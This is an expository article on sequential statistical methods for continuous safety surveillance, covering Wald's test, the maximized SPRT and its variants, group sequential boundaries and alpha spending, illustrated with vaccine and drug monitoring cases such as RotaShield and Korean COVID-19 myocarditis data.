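# Sequential statistical testing for continuous safety monitoring, from vaccines to deployed AI models

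## Safety monitoring after release and the cost of repeated testing

Sequential statistical testing means repeatedly analyzing data as they accumulate while keeping the chance of a false alarm below a limit set in advance. The statistician Abraham Wald devised the classic test of this kind in the 1940s for quality control in manufacturing. Statisticians later adapted the idea to clinical trials, and since the mid-2000s public health agencies have used it to monitor vaccines and drugs already in use, often with new data every week. Monitoring an AI model in public use is the same kind of problem, because far more people use the model than any test before release can include, and its operator can count harmful events as they come in.

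### Why trials miss rare harms

Kulldorff and Silva (2017), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, give two reasons why trials before approval can miss a serious harm. The harm may affect only people whom the trial excluded, such as the frail, or it may be too rare to appear in the trial's sample. For example, if a vaccine causes a dangerous reaction in one recipient in 10,000, a trial that vaccinates 3,000 people has a 74% chance of including no cases. Giving the same vaccine to four million children would injure about 400 of them.

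Davis (2013), in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, traces weekly monitoring in the United States to two safety problems that were discovered late. The painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) left the market in 2004, although some researchers have argued that its cardiovascular risk was visible up to four years earlier. RotaShield, a rotavirus vaccine for infants, came into use in late 1998. By July 1999 doctors and parents had reported enough cases of intussusception, a form of bowel obstruction, to cause concern, and formal studies then found that the risk was more than 20 times higher than usual in days 3 to 14 after vaccination. Over 500,000 infants had received at least one dose by the time the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine.

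Voluntary reports of this kind are incomplete and lack a denominator, since nobody reports the children who stayed well. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and four health maintenance organisations started in 1990, has the denominator because it links each member's vaccinations to their later diagnoses. In 2003 its investigators analysed old records as though they had arrived week by week, and found the RotaShield problem with relative ease. Routine weekly monitoring began in 2005. An early study, *Real-time vaccine safety surveillance for the early detection of adverse events*, followed a new meningococcal vaccine for adolescents using files that eight health plans updated every week. This practice is called rapid cycle analysis, and *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* (Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues, 2025) describes how it has since spread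 to other data sources.

### One cycle of surveillance

In *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea*, Jeong, Cho and colleagues (2026) ran the procedure on a national database. For example, they used it to monitor for myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, in about 11.4 million people aged 18 to 39 who received a first dose of an mRNA vaccine.

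For each recipient, the analysts open a risk window, the days after exposure when the product could plausibly cause the harm, and count only the cases within it. The windows for this group total 349,949,622 person-days, or about 31 days per person. For anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction that comes on quickly, they total about one day per person. Insurance records from 2018 give a background rate of 1.93 myocarditis cases per 100,000 person-years at this age. Multiplying this rate by the person-time gives the expected count, µ, the number of cases that would have occurred by now if the vaccine added no risk. Here µ is about 18.5, while the records held 146 cases. Dividing 146 by 18.5 gives an estimate of 7.89 for the relative risk (RR), the event rate with the product divided by the rate without it. Both µ and the RR estimate depend on the background rate, and so on the choice of comparator,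 the people or period that supply that rate.

The monthly replay could detect a signal before these final totals were in. Each month brought a look, an analysis of all the data gathered so far, and monitoring continued until the test crossed its threshold. It crossed on 30 September 2021, with 11 cases against roughly 1.6 expected. The Korean disease agency announced a causal link five and a half months later, on 14 March 2022. This comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because Jeong and colleagues did the analysis in retrospect. They also point out that Korean doctors had already heard of myocarditis from abroad and may have recorded the diagnosis more readily.

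A signal occurs when the test statistic crosses its threshold. It warrants investigation but does not prove harm. When Datalink monitoring suggested that a combined measles, mumps, rubella and varicella vaccine doubled the risk of seizures compared with separate injections (RR 1.98), the CDC changed its recommendation only after confirmatory analyses. The absence of a signal can also be useful. After the launch of the meningococcal vaccine, there were a few reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, but the weekly Datalink results showed no increase. According to Davis, this allowed the national programme to continue, though everyone understood that only a much larger study could settle the question.

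A long risk window delays the data and can dilute the effect. Kulldorff and Silva count events by the date of exposure, so with a window of W days the tally for everyone exposed up to day t is complete only on day t + W. Suppose a vaccine multiplies the risk by five in the first week and leaves it unchanged afterwards. The relative risk over a 42-day window is then only 1.67. Over a seven-day window it is five, but that window contains a sixth of the background events and misses any later harm. The rotavirus trial described in *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* monitored intussusception over both days 1–7 and days 1–42.

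### What a surveillance system should be good at

The null hypothesis is that the product adds no risk (RR = 1). Some systems tolerate a small excess. Jeong and colleagues tested RR ≤ m, with m chosen for each outcome, and their published counts and statistics for myocarditis fit m = 1.5. A signal raised when the null hypothesis is true is a false alarm, and the type I error, or alpha, is the probability of at least one false alarm over the whole planned period of surveillance. Power is the probability of a signal before surveillance ends if the true RR is a stated value above 1, so a power figure can't be interpreted without that RR. Time to signal is how long the test takes to signal a real risk. Statisticians usually measure it in expected events; if µ grows by half an event a week, a time to signal of 7 means 14 weeks.

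At a given alpha, a designer trades off power, time to signal, and the amount of data gathered when no signal comes. Kulldorff and Silva argue that trials and surveillance rank these differently. In a trial, recruiting patients is expensive, so the final sample size matters most after power. A short delay in finding a harm affects only the trial's own patients. Once a surveillance system is running, a few more months of data cost little and can raise power substantially. In their calculations for a product that doubles the risk, extending the maximum length of surveillance from 10 to 20 expected events raises power from 0.685 to 0.921. Delay matters more in surveillance because the whole population is using the product, and most of it is outside the surveillance system. The Datalink has had about nine million members at a time, roughly 3% of the US population, so if uptake is similar elsewhere,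 each extra case among its members corresponds to about thirty outside it.

The RotaShield case suggests how useful faster detection might be. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* (Suling and Pigeot, 2012) reports that a sequential test on old Datalink records detected the excess of intussusception after 2,589 doses. The investigators knew which harm to look for, and many more infants across the country would have been vaccinated by the time the Datalink reached that number. Even so, 2,589 doses is far fewer than the half a million infants who received the vaccine.

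### What repeated looks do to a 5% test

If speed matters so much, the obvious plan is to run an ordinary significance test every week and raise the alarm the first time p falls below 0.05. The trouble is that each look is another chance for a false alarm. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe worked out the size of the effect in 1969, and Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, tabulated it for a two-sided 5% test at equally spaced looks:

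| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false alarm |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| no limit | 100% |

A year of weekly looks is close to the table's row for 50 looks. If the looks were independent, the chance of a false alarm would be 23% after five looks and 40% after ten. The true figures are lower because each look reuses all the earlier data, so a test that wasn't significant last week probably won't be significant this week. The chance of a false alarm still rises with more looks, and if the looks continue indefinitely, a false alarm is certain.

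Testing repeatedly at the 5% level raises the chance of a false alarm well above 5%. The textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* quotes the 1969 results as 14.2% after five looks and 37.4% after 100. For ten looks, the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* gives nearly 20%. A simulation in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), with 20,000 runs of 100 looks each, gave 37.6%, close to the 1969 figure. Pocock's table assumes normally distributed measurements, though he says that other kinds of data behave much the same way. Safety monitoring usually uses a one-sided test for more harm. For such tests, *Data monitoring committees for clinical trials evaluating treatments of COVID-19* (2020) finds that repeated testing produces a false alarm about 10% of the time at the 2.5% level and about 20% at the 5% level.

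Pocock's remedy is a stricter significance threshold at each look, 0.0158 for five looks and 0.0106 for ten. He applied it to a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma with five planned analyses. At the last one, tumours had shrunk in 23 of 67 patients on one treatment and 31 of 59 on the other. That difference is significant at the 5% level in an ordinary test but not under the stricter threshold, and Pocock describes the result as interesting but inconclusive. The drawback of the correction is that investigators must decide beforehand how many looks they will take.

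### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

Wald's test does without a planned number of looks. It asks at every moment how much better one hypothesis accounts for the data than another. For rare harms, the usual model treats the number of events c as a Poisson variable, with mean µ if the product is harmless and mean rµ if it multiplies the risk by r. The likelihood ratio divides the probability of the observed count under RR = r by its probability under RR = 1:

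LR = [e^(−rµ) (rµ)^c / c!] / [e^(−µ) µ^c / c!] = e^((1−r)µ) × r^c

Taking logarithms gives

LLR = c × ln r − (r − 1) × µ

Each event raises the statistic by ln r. Between events, it falls by r − 1 for each unit of expected count. The analyst signals when LR rises to an upper boundary A, stops and accepts the null hypothesis when it falls to a lower boundary B, and otherwise keeps monitoring.

Wald derived the two boundaries, A and B, from the target error rates. Every possible history of the data that ends at the upper boundary is at least A times as probable under RR = r as under RR = 1. The probabilities of these histories sum to the power, 1 − β, under RR = r and to α under RR = 1, where β is the chance of missing a risk of size r. Hence 1 − β is at least A times α, and A can be no larger than (1 − β)/α. The same reasoning for histories that end at the lower boundary shows that B can be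 no smaller than β/(1 − α). Wald set A and B equal to these limits. The resulting error rates are approximate, since an event can carry the statistic past the upper boundary instead of exactly onto it. The argument doesn't depend on the number of looks, because it already counts every history that ever reaches a boundary.

With alpha at 0.05 and power at 0.80, A is 16 and B is 0.21, or 2.77 and −1.56 on the log scale. For r = 2, the test signals once c reaches 4 + 1.44µ and accepts the null hypothesis once c is at or below 1.44µ − 2.25. These limits are two parallel lines on a chart of events against expected events. At the end of September 2021, the Korean group had 11 cases against 1.6 expected, and seven would have been enough for a signal.

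The weak point is r. The user has to name one relative risk in advance, and the answer can depend on it. The Datalink team began with Wald's test and, when a new combination vaccine came in, had little evidence to guide the choice, so it tried both r = 1.2 and r = 2.0. According to Davis the test for a doubling signalled, while the test for a 20% increase concluded that there was no added risk at all. (With Poisson counts both verdicts cannot come from the same look, because any count that favours RR = 2 over RR = 1 also favours RR = 1.2 over RR = 1. Presumably an early cluster of cases stopped the first test while the second ran on.)

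Davis illustrates the problem with the reverse case, in which the true relative risk is 1.2. If events arrive at exactly that pace and the boundaries are as above, the test with r = 2 reaches its lower boundary after about nine expected events. It ends monitoring without a signal, even though the product causes harm, because the likelihood ratio favors a relative risk of 1 over 2. The test with r = 1.2 does signal, but only after about 148 expected events. Choosing a small r as a precaution also delays the signal when the harm is large. If the product doubles the risk, the test with r = 1.2 needs about 17 expected events to signal, compared with about 7 for the test with r = 2.

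Suling and Pigeot count this as one of two practical limits of Wald's test. The other is that µ must be known. Nobody knows the size of a new product's harm before it has been seen, so Martin Kulldorff, a biostatistician on the project, replaced the single named r with whichever raised risk best fits the data at each look. The resulting test is called the maximized sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT).

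## The maximized sequential probability ratio test

Kulldorff and colleagues published the theory of the MaxSPRT in 2011, but the Datalink had already been using the test for some years. *Real-time vaccine safety surveillance for the early detection of adverse events* presented the test as a new method in 2007.

### The Poisson statistic

Wald's likelihood ratio for a named relative risk r is e^((1−r)µ) × r^c. The MaxSPRT keeps the formula but takes r from the data, using at each look whichever value above 1 makes the ratio largest. To find that value, take the logarithm, c ln r − (r − 1)µ, and differentiate with respect to r. The slope is c/r − µ, which is zero at r = c/µ. So the best-fitting relative risk is just the observed count divided by the expected count. Putting it back into the logarithm gives the statistic:

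LLR = (µ − c) + c × ln(c/µ)

The LLR is zero when c ≤ µ, because no r above 1 fits the data better than r = 1. If the null hypothesis is RR ≤ m instead of RR = 1, as in the Korean study by Jeong and colleagues, mµ replaces µ throughout. For example, m is 1.1 if a 10% excess is tolerable.

Nieminen (2017), in *Vaccine safety surveillance with self-controlled study designs*, explains that the maximized test has an advantage when the true risk is far from the one specified in advance. Suppose the analyst specifies r = 1.2 and the true relative risk is 6. The data are then improbable under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio grows slowly. For example, with 12 events against an expected count of 2, Wald's statistic is only 1.79, below the required 2.77 (at alpha 0.05 and power 0.80). The maximized statistic for the same data is 11.5.

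The MaxSPRT needs a higher threshold than Wald's test to keep false alarms at 5%, because its maximized statistic is at least as large as Wald's for every r above 1, even when the product is harmless. For surveillance that lasts up to 20 expected events, the threshold is 3.628. Wald's test signals a little sooner than the MaxSPRT if r is chosen correctly, but it can signal much later if r is chosen poorly. For example, if events arrive steadily at twice the expected rate, the MaxSPRT signals after about 9.4 expected events, while Wald's test needs 7 with r = 2 and 17 with r = 1.2.

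### Why there is one boundary and an end date

Unlike Wald's test, the MaxSPRT can't have a lower boundary, because its statistic never falls below zero. No matter how reassuring the data are, some r just above 1 fits them almost as well as r = 1 does. If the expected count is 3, for example, the LLR is 0 whether three events occur or none.

If the test has not signalled, monitoring ends when the expected count reaches T, the length of surveillance. T corresponds roughly to a number of people exposed, adjusted for their age and other characteristics. If uptake is slower than planned, the test runs for more months but uses the same amount of data.

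A test with a fixed threshold needs a limit on how long it runs. For large µ, the LLR is close to z²/2, where z = (c − µ)/√µ is the standardized excess, and random variation in z eventually pushes the LLR past any fixed threshold. A longer test needs a higher threshold, though the threshold rises slowly. In Kulldorff and Silva's tables, the critical value at alpha = 0.05 is 2.854 for T = 1, 3.468 for T = 10, 3.952 for T = 100 and 4.325 for T = 1,000.

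Kulldorff and Silva say that a test rejects the alternative hypothesis if it reaches T without a signal. That wording is too strong for short surveillance, because at T = 20 the test misses a true relative risk of 1.5 more often than it detects it.

### How to find the critical value

Between events the expected count grows and the LLR falls, so a signal can only come at the moment an event occurs. This turns the test into a list of deadlines. The nth event causes a signal if it arrives before the expected count has reached some limit µ(n), and that limit depends only on the threshold. Kulldorff and Silva find the threshold by trial:

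1. Choose a trial threshold halfway between 0 and 50.
2. For each n, solve LLR = threshold for µ. The solution is the deadline µ(n). Any deadline beyond T becomes T.
3. Calculate the probability that at least one event beats its deadline when RR = 1. If time runs in units of expected events, a harmless product produces events at an average rate of one per unit, and the Poisson distribution gives the probability exactly.
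4. If the probability is above alpha, raise the threshold, and if it is below, lower it. Each round halves the remaining range. By their count, 27 rounds are enough for a precision of eight decimal places.

With T = 20 and alpha = 0.05, the procedure ends at 3.628. These are some of the deadlines that follow from it:

| Event | Signals if it arrives before µ reaches | Observed ÷ expected at the deadline |
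| --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 0.0099 | 101 |
| 2nd | 0.128 | 15.6 |
| 3rd | 0.373 | 8.0 |
| 4th | 0.709 | 5.6 |
| 5th | 1.11 | 4.5 |
| 10th | 3.71 | 2.7 |
| 20th | 10.2 | 2.0 |
| 34th | 20 (end of surveillance) | 1.7 |

For example, suppose the expected count has reached 5. Twelve events give (5 − 12) + 12 × ln(12/5) = 3.51, which is too low to signal, but thirteen give (5 − 13) + 13 × ln(13/5) = 4.42, which is high enough. A single event is enough for a signal if it arrives when the expected count is below about 0.01.

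The first few terms of the probability in step 3 are easy to work out by hand. For a harmless product, the probability that the first event occurs before µ = 0.0099 and causes a signal is 1 − e^(−0.0099), or 1.0%. For the second event to cause the signal, no event may occur before 0.0099 and at least two must occur between 0.0099 and 0.128, which has a probability of 0.6%. The third event adds another 0.4%. Continuing to the end of surveillance brings the total to 5%.

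Simulation finds the critical value with less algebra. In *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2023) start from the planned number of looks and the number of new events they expect at each one. For each simulated surveillance period, they assume RR = 1, draw a Poisson count for each look, compute the LLR at each look from the cumulative count, and keep the largest value. They repeat this about a million times and set the critical value to the lowest threshold that no more than 5% of these maxima exceed. With that many runs, the random error in the estimated type I error is about 0.02 percentage points. Schuemie and colleagues prefer this approach because it is easier to understand and to extend to other models.

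The two methods give somewhat different critical values for the same T because the exact values assume continuous monitoring, while the simulation uses the actual schedule of looks. Real data arrive in weekly or monthly batches, and a statistic that crosses the threshold between looks may fall back below it before the next one. Applying a continuous threshold to monthly data therefore produces fewer false alarms than alpha allows and somewhat reduces power. Analysts can also set a separate critical value for each look under an alpha spending plan, which fixes in advance how much of the type I error each look may use. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* calculates such values exactly, again from the Poisson distribution.

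### Requiring a minimum number of events

Few safety officials would want to act on one case, so some surveillance teams have ignored signals based on fewer than two or three events while keeping the ordinary critical value. This makes the test more conservative than necessary. At T = 20, signals on the first or second event account for 1.6 of the 5 percentage points of type I error, and a team that ignores them without lowering the critical value gains no power to detect a problem at later events.

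Kulldorff and Silva recalculate the critical value so that the type I error is still 5% when a minimum number of events is required. If a signal requires at least three events, the critical value at T = 20 falls from 3.628 to 3.288. The 12 events at µ = 5, which were just short of a signal before, are now enough for one. The next table shows how different minimums affect the test at T = 20. The figures for a tenfold risk are from the 2015 preprint by Kulldorff and Silva, and mean times to signal are in expected events.

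| Minimum events | Critical value | Power, RR = 2 | Mean time to signal, RR = 2 | RR = 4 | RR = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.628 | 0.921 | 6.96 | 1.41 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 3.288 | 0.936 | 6.62 | 1.37 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 2.998 | 0.948 | 6.57 | 1.65 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 2.717 | 0.957 | 6.96 | 2.51 | 1.00 |

When the true risk is doubled, requiring at least three events before a signal, instead of one, improves both power and speed. The two don't usually improve together, but they do here because signaling on one or two events uses type I error inefficiently when the true risk is moderate. Such early signals help only when the risk is very large, and even for a tenfold risk, the three-event minimum delays the signal by just 0.05 expected events.

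The best minimum number of events depends on the true relative risk (RR), which is unknown. In designs with 95% power to detect RR = 1.5, the fastest choice is ten events if the true RR is 1.5, six if it is 2, three if it is 3 and two if it is 4. Kulldorff and Silva give more weight to the larger risks because each week of delay then harms more people. They consider any minimum from three to six reasonable and recommend four as a single default. If power is held constant, the drawback is a slightly longer T when the product turns out to be safe.

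Requiring a minimum number of events before signaling doesn't allow the team to start collecting data later, because the first three or four people exposed could all have the reaction. A late start needs its own critical values. With T = 20 and RR = 4, starting the analysis only after three expected events raises the mean time to signal from 1.41 to 3.17. Kulldorff and Silva found a few cases where the same late start shortened the mean time, such as from 29.9 to 27.2 with T = 100 and RR = 1.5. But a minimum number of events gives the same improvement, so they see no reason to delay on purpose.

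### Power and time to signal

The choice of T matters more than the choice of minimum. The following table gives Kulldorff and Silva's results for the ordinary test with a minimum of one event. Each cell shows the power, then the mean time to signal, measured in expected events.

| T | RR = 1.5 | RR = 2 | RR = 3 | RR = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.190; 1.82 | 0.447; 2.09 | 0.876; 1.78 | 0.987; 1.22 |
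| 10 | 0.280; 4.02 | 0.685; 4.13 | 0.989; 2.45 | 1.000; 1.35 |
| 20 | 0.450; 8.68 | 0.921; 6.96 | 1.000; 2.67 | 1.000; 1.41 |
| 50 | 0.803; 20.45 | 1.000; 8.94 | 1.000; 2.82 | 1.000; 1.48 |
| 100 | 0.978; 29.93 | 1.000; 9.30 | 1.000; 2.92 | 1.000; 1.53 |
| 200 | 1.000; 33.00 | 1.000; 9.62 | 1.000; 3.01 | 1.000; 1.58 |

The mean time to signal includes only the runs that signal, so the short times in the upper left of the table are misleading. At T = 5 and RR = 1.5, the mean is 1.82 expected events, but four runs in five never signal. The runs that do signal had an early cluster of cases. At T = 200, the mean for the same risk is 33, but the longer test is better here because nearly every run signals.

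Where power is already close to 1, the delay from a longer T is a real drawback. A longer T needs a higher threshold, which slows every signal. For RR = 4, going from T = 20 to T = 200 adds 0.17 expected events to the mean time to signal, or two to three days if the expected count grows by half an event a week. The same change raises the power to detect RR = 1.5 from 0.450 to almost 1, so a designer who is unsure about T should usually choose a larger one.

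The time available limits how large T can be. At half an expected event a week, T = 20 takes 40 weeks, T = 50 takes almost two years and T = 200 takes nearly eight. By then the manufacturer may well have replaced the product. For a very rare harm, a system that covers a few million people can detect a fourfold risk within weeks but may never accumulate enough data to detect a 50% increase.

The number of people under surveillance who are harmed before the signal can also be calculated from the table. With a relative risk of RR, the product causes RR − 1 extra cases for each expected one. At T = 200, where the test detects nearly every risk in the table, there are about 17 extra cases before the signal for RR = 1.5, 10 for RR = 2, 6 for RR = 3 and 5 for RR = 4. The delay in weeks falls steeply as the risk grows, but the number of extra cases falls much less. These figures assume that the relative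 risk is constant from launch. A risk that appears later takes longer to detect, because the cumulative count still includes the early months without extra cases.

### The binomial version

The Poisson version treats µ as known. Many studies instead count events in a comparison group over the same period. Some match each vaccinated person with one or more unvaccinated people. Self-controlled studies compare two periods for the same person, such as the two weeks after vaccination and the four weeks after that.

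Each event then falls on either the exposed or the unexposed side. If the vaccine adds no risk, the probability p that an event falls on the exposed side depends only on how the observation time divides between the two. With one unvaccinated match per vaccinated person and equal follow-up, p is 1/2. With a 14-day risk window and a 28-day control window, it is 1/3. If c of the n events so far are on the exposed side, the statistic is

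LLR = c × ln[(c/n) / p] + (n − c) × ln[((n − c)/n) / (1 − p)]

It is zero when c/n is at most p, and the second term is zero when c = n. The estimated relative risk is c/(n − c) times (1 − p)/p.

Nieminen applied this version to old Finnish hospital records of febrile seizures, which are convulsions with fever in young children. He compared days 0–13 after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine with days 14–41. The test signalled, as he had expected from existing knowledge of the vaccine, with an estimated relative risk of 1.59. This corresponds to 44% of the seizures occurring in the first third of the 42 days.

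In the binomial version, a maximum number of events replaces T. Each new event raises the exposed count by one with probability p and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The analyst can therefore calculate the probability of every possible count after each event, removing the paths that have already crossed the threshold. The total probability of the removed paths is the type I error. The matching ratio may vary from week to week or between health plans, and Kulldorff and Silva point to an exact method that allows a different number of controls for each exposed person.

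The binomial version in effect requires a minimum number of events. With one control per exposed person and a harmless vaccine, the first four events all occur in exposed people with probability 1/16, or 6.25%, so no test at the 5% level can signal on that evidence.

A concurrent comparison also needs more data, because the comparison count is subject to chance too. In the Poisson example, 13 events against a known expected count of 5 gave an LLR of 4.42. If the 5 is instead a count of events in an equally large control group, the binomial LLR is 1.84. The advantage of a concurrent comparison is that it depends less on old records, which may describe different people or different diagnostic habits. The 2007 Datalink study used both the Poisson and binomial versions for the meningococcal vaccine.

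### The conditional version

A historical rate is an estimate from a finite number of past cases. If there are only a few, the expected count may be far off. An unusually quiet year in the records, for example, can make the expected count too low, and the Poisson test will then overstate the evidence against the vaccine. The conditional MaxSPRT accounts for the uncertainty in the historical rate. In *Framework for Implementation of Poisson MaxSPRT Technique with Variations for Vaccine Safety*, a guide written around an Australian database of reported reactions, Samiullah, Buttery and colleagues reserve it for cases where the background information is insufficient.

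Suppose the records contain H events in V person-years, and the vaccinated group has so far had c events in P person-years. The conditional test treats the event counts as fixed and the person-time it took to reach them as random. If the vaccine adds no risk, both groups share one rate, and the best estimate of it is (c + H)/(P + V). The statistic compares each group's own rate with this pooled one:

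LLR = c × ln[(c/P) / ((c + H)/(P + V))] + H × ln[(H/V) / ((c + H)/(P + V))]

As before, the statistic is zero if the vaccinated group's rate is no higher than the historical rate. The formula is the binomial one with n = c + H and p = P/(P + V), but the critical values differ because the historical count is complete before surveillance begins.

In the earlier example of 13 events against an expected 5, the LLR depends on how many past events were used to estimate the 5. With five past events, the LLR is 1.84, the same as with a control group of equal size. It is 3.44 with 25 past events and 4.12 with 100, and it approaches the Poisson value of 4.42 as the number grows.

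How many past events are enough for the simpler Poisson test? The estimated expected count has a relative error of about 1/√H, which raises the variance of the difference between observed and expected events from µ to µ(1 + µ/H). The effect is greatest at the end of surveillance, when µ = T. If H equals T, the variance doubles, and a single one-sided test at the 5% level would give a false alarm about 12% of the time. With H at five times T the figure is 6.7%, and at ten times T it is 5.8%. These figures use a normal approximation and one look, so they are only a guide. A reasonable rule of thumb is to use the conditional version unless the records contain at least five times as many events as T. For T = 20, that means 100 past cases. (A long record removes only random error, and a precise background rate can still be the wrong one for the people who choose to be vaccinated.)

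The conditional test came into use before its exact theory was complete. *Exact conditional maximized sequential probability ratio test adjusted for covariates* (2019) gives exact critical values, power and expected time to signal. A further extension, *maximized sequential probability ratio test regression*, covers cases where the vaccine's effect varies with age or another recorded characteristic. It fits a regression within the sequential test and works with the Poisson, binomial and conditional versions.

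## Group sequential boundaries and data that arrive late or change

The MaxSPRT works best when new data come in every week or so. Many databases are updated less often, and their analysts test only a few times, after each large batch. Statisticians developed these group sequential tests for clinical trials, where a monitoring committee might meet five times over several years. Drug and vaccine monitors have since adopted them, but their data often arrive late and sometimes change after a test.

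### Thresholds for five looks

At each look, the analyst computes the standardized excess, z, which is (c − µ)/√µ for event counts. Pocock's rule applies the same threshold to z at every look. With five looks and a two-sided 5% test, the threshold is 2.41, which corresponds to the significance level of 0.0158 in his lymphoma trial. In 1979 O'Brien and Fleming proposed a threshold that starts high and falls as data accumulate. At look k of K, it equals a constant divided by √(k/K), and with five looks it falls from 4.56 to 2.04.

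In *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs*, Stallard, Todd and colleagues (2020) calculated the cumulative type I error for each rule at each look. The totals end at 2.5% because a two-sided 5% test allows a 2.5% chance of a false alarm in the direction of harm.

| Look | Pocock threshold | O'Brien-Fleming threshold | Type I error used, Pocock | Type I error used, O'Brien-Fleming |
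| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.41 | 4.56 | 0.79% | under 0.01% |
| 2 | 2.41 | 3.23 | 1.38% | 0.06% |
| 3 | 2.41 | 2.63 | 1.83% | 0.45% |
| 4 | 2.41 | 2.28 | 2.19% | 1.28% |
| 5 | 2.41 | 2.04 | 2.50% | 2.50% |

The last O'Brien-Fleming threshold is close to 1.96, the threshold for a single test at the end, so a trial that runs to the end loses little power by having looked earlier. The rule is popular in trials mainly for this reason.

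Wang and Tsiatis put both rules into one family in 1987. Their threshold at look k is C × (k/K)^(Δ − 1/2), where the designer chooses Δ and then finds the C that gives the right total type I error. Setting Δ to 1/2 gives Pocock's rule, and setting it to 0 gives O'Brien and Fleming's. With Δ set to 1/4, the threshold falls from about 3.2 to about 2.1.

The difference is easier to see in event counts. Suppose surveillance lasts until T = 20, with a look after every four expected events. The z thresholds then translate into these counts:

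| Expected count at the look | Events for a signal, Pocock | Events for a signal, O'Brien-Fleming |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 9 | 14 |
| 8 | 15 | 18 |
| 12 | 21 | 22 |
| 16 | 26 | 26 |
| 20 | 31 | 30 |

The O'Brien-Fleming rule requires the same excess, about 9.1 events, at every look. Under Pocock's rule, the required excess grows from 4.8 events at the first look to 10.8 at the last. If a product triples the risk, about 12 events will have occurred by the first look, and the chance of a signal then is 84% under Pocock's rule and 32% under O'Brien-Fleming. The O'Brien-Fleming rule is slightly better at detecting a small added risk, which seldom shows up before the last look.

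Safety monitoring needs to catch large risks early, so a flat threshold, or one that falls only a little, usually suits it better than the O'Brien-Fleming shape. Stallard and colleagues also caution that the O'Brien-Fleming thresholds almost match those of a Bayesian trial whose investigators start out convinced that the new treatment is worse than the standard one, and who give that belief twice the weight of all the data the trial will collect. They find it hard to imagine anyone running a trial with such an opinion. In a test for harm, the equivalent would be a firm belief at launch that the product prevents the injury. Pocock's rule corresponds to having no prior opinion, though Stallard and colleagues note the criticism that it makes early stopping too likely.

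Both tables rely on the normal distribution, which is a poor approximation when counts are small. If a harmless product has four expected events, the probability of nine or more is 2.1%, nearly three times the 0.79% intended at the first look under Pocock's rule. Safety teams therefore prefer exact Poisson or binomial calculations. The R package Sequential, described in CRAN's *Exact Sequential Analysis for Poisson and Binomial Data* (2025), is a standard tool for these.

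### Alpha spending

The original Pocock and O'Brien-Fleming rules require a fixed number of equally spaced looks, but surveillance rarely follows its planned schedule. *A Synthesis of Current Surveillance Planning Methods for the Sequential Monitoring* (Nelson, Wellman and colleagues, 2016) describes how Mini-Sentinel, a pilot system of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), monitored the anticoagulant rivaroxaban. The plan had five looks, the first at 35% of the full sample of about 16,000 new users. By the time the team had finished the plan and could run a test, the data already included about 15,000 new users.

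Lan and DeMets solved the scheduling problem in 1983 with alpha spending. The designer chooses a function α*(t) for the total type I error that the test may have used by the time a fraction t of the planned information is in. For Poisson counts, t is µ/T. The function starts at 0 and reaches alpha at t = 1. Lan and DeMets gave one function that approximates Pocock's rule and one that approximates O'Brien and Fleming's:

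Pocock type: α*(t) = α × ln(1 + (e − 1) × t)

O'Brien-Fleming type: α*(t) = 2 × [1 − Φ(z/√t)]

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function, and z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α/2. (Stallard and colleagues print α instead of α/2, but that would make the function end at 2α.) With α at 2.5%, the Pocock type allows 0.74% at t = 0.2 and 1.77% at t = 0.6. The O'Brien-Fleming type allows almost nothing at t = 0.2 and 0.38% at t = 0.6.

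The simplest function, α*(t) = αt, illustrates how an analyst turns a spending plan into thresholds. With five equally spaced looks and alpha at 2.5%, the analyst can spend 0.5% at each look. The first threshold is 2.58, the value that z exceeds by chance 0.5% of the time. The second is 2.49, which a harmless product has a 0.5% chance of crossing at the second look without having crossed the first threshold. It is lower because some of the histories with a high z at the second look have already caused a signal at the first. The remaining thresholds are 2.41, 2.34 and 2.28.

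Each threshold depends only on the earlier thresholds and on how much data each look contained, so the analyst can calculate it at the time of that look. The number of looks can also change during monitoring. In the rivaroxaban case, a Pocock-type function would have allocated 96% of alpha to the first look, making the procedure almost the same as a single test.

Smaller departures from the plan matter much less. The Vaccine Safety Datalink planned 12 looks for Pentacel, a combination vaccine for infants. The second look was due at 36,808 doses but took place at 37,851 because the data came in weekly batches. With a planned maximum of about 72,000 doses and alpha at 5%, a Pocock-type spending function would have raised the cumulative alpha allowed by that look from 3.15% to 3.22%. The Pentacel team adjusted its thresholds for such changes, and Nelson and colleagues reported that the adjustments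 were small.

The timing of the looks still must not depend on the results. If a team adds a look because the excess seems to be growing, the chance of a false alarm can rise above alpha.

Because events are whole numbers, a look often can't use all the type I error the plan allows. For example, one more event might take the error from 1.2% to 11% when the plan allows 2.5%. The Sentinel Initiative's *ICPE 2018 Sequential and SequentialDesign Workshop* (2018) calls the loss of this unused error "alpha wasting". A spending plan avoids the loss by carrying the unused error forward to later looks.

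### Continuous or grouped looks

Nelson and colleagues note that continuous testing finds real risks sooner on average than less frequent testing, but has less power for a fixed amount of data because more looks require a higher threshold. At T = 20, the MaxSPRT detects a doubled risk 92% of the time. A single test at the end, which signals if there are at least 29 events, detects it 97% of the time. But the single test can't signal before 20 expected events have accumulated, while the MaxSPRT signals after about seven on average.

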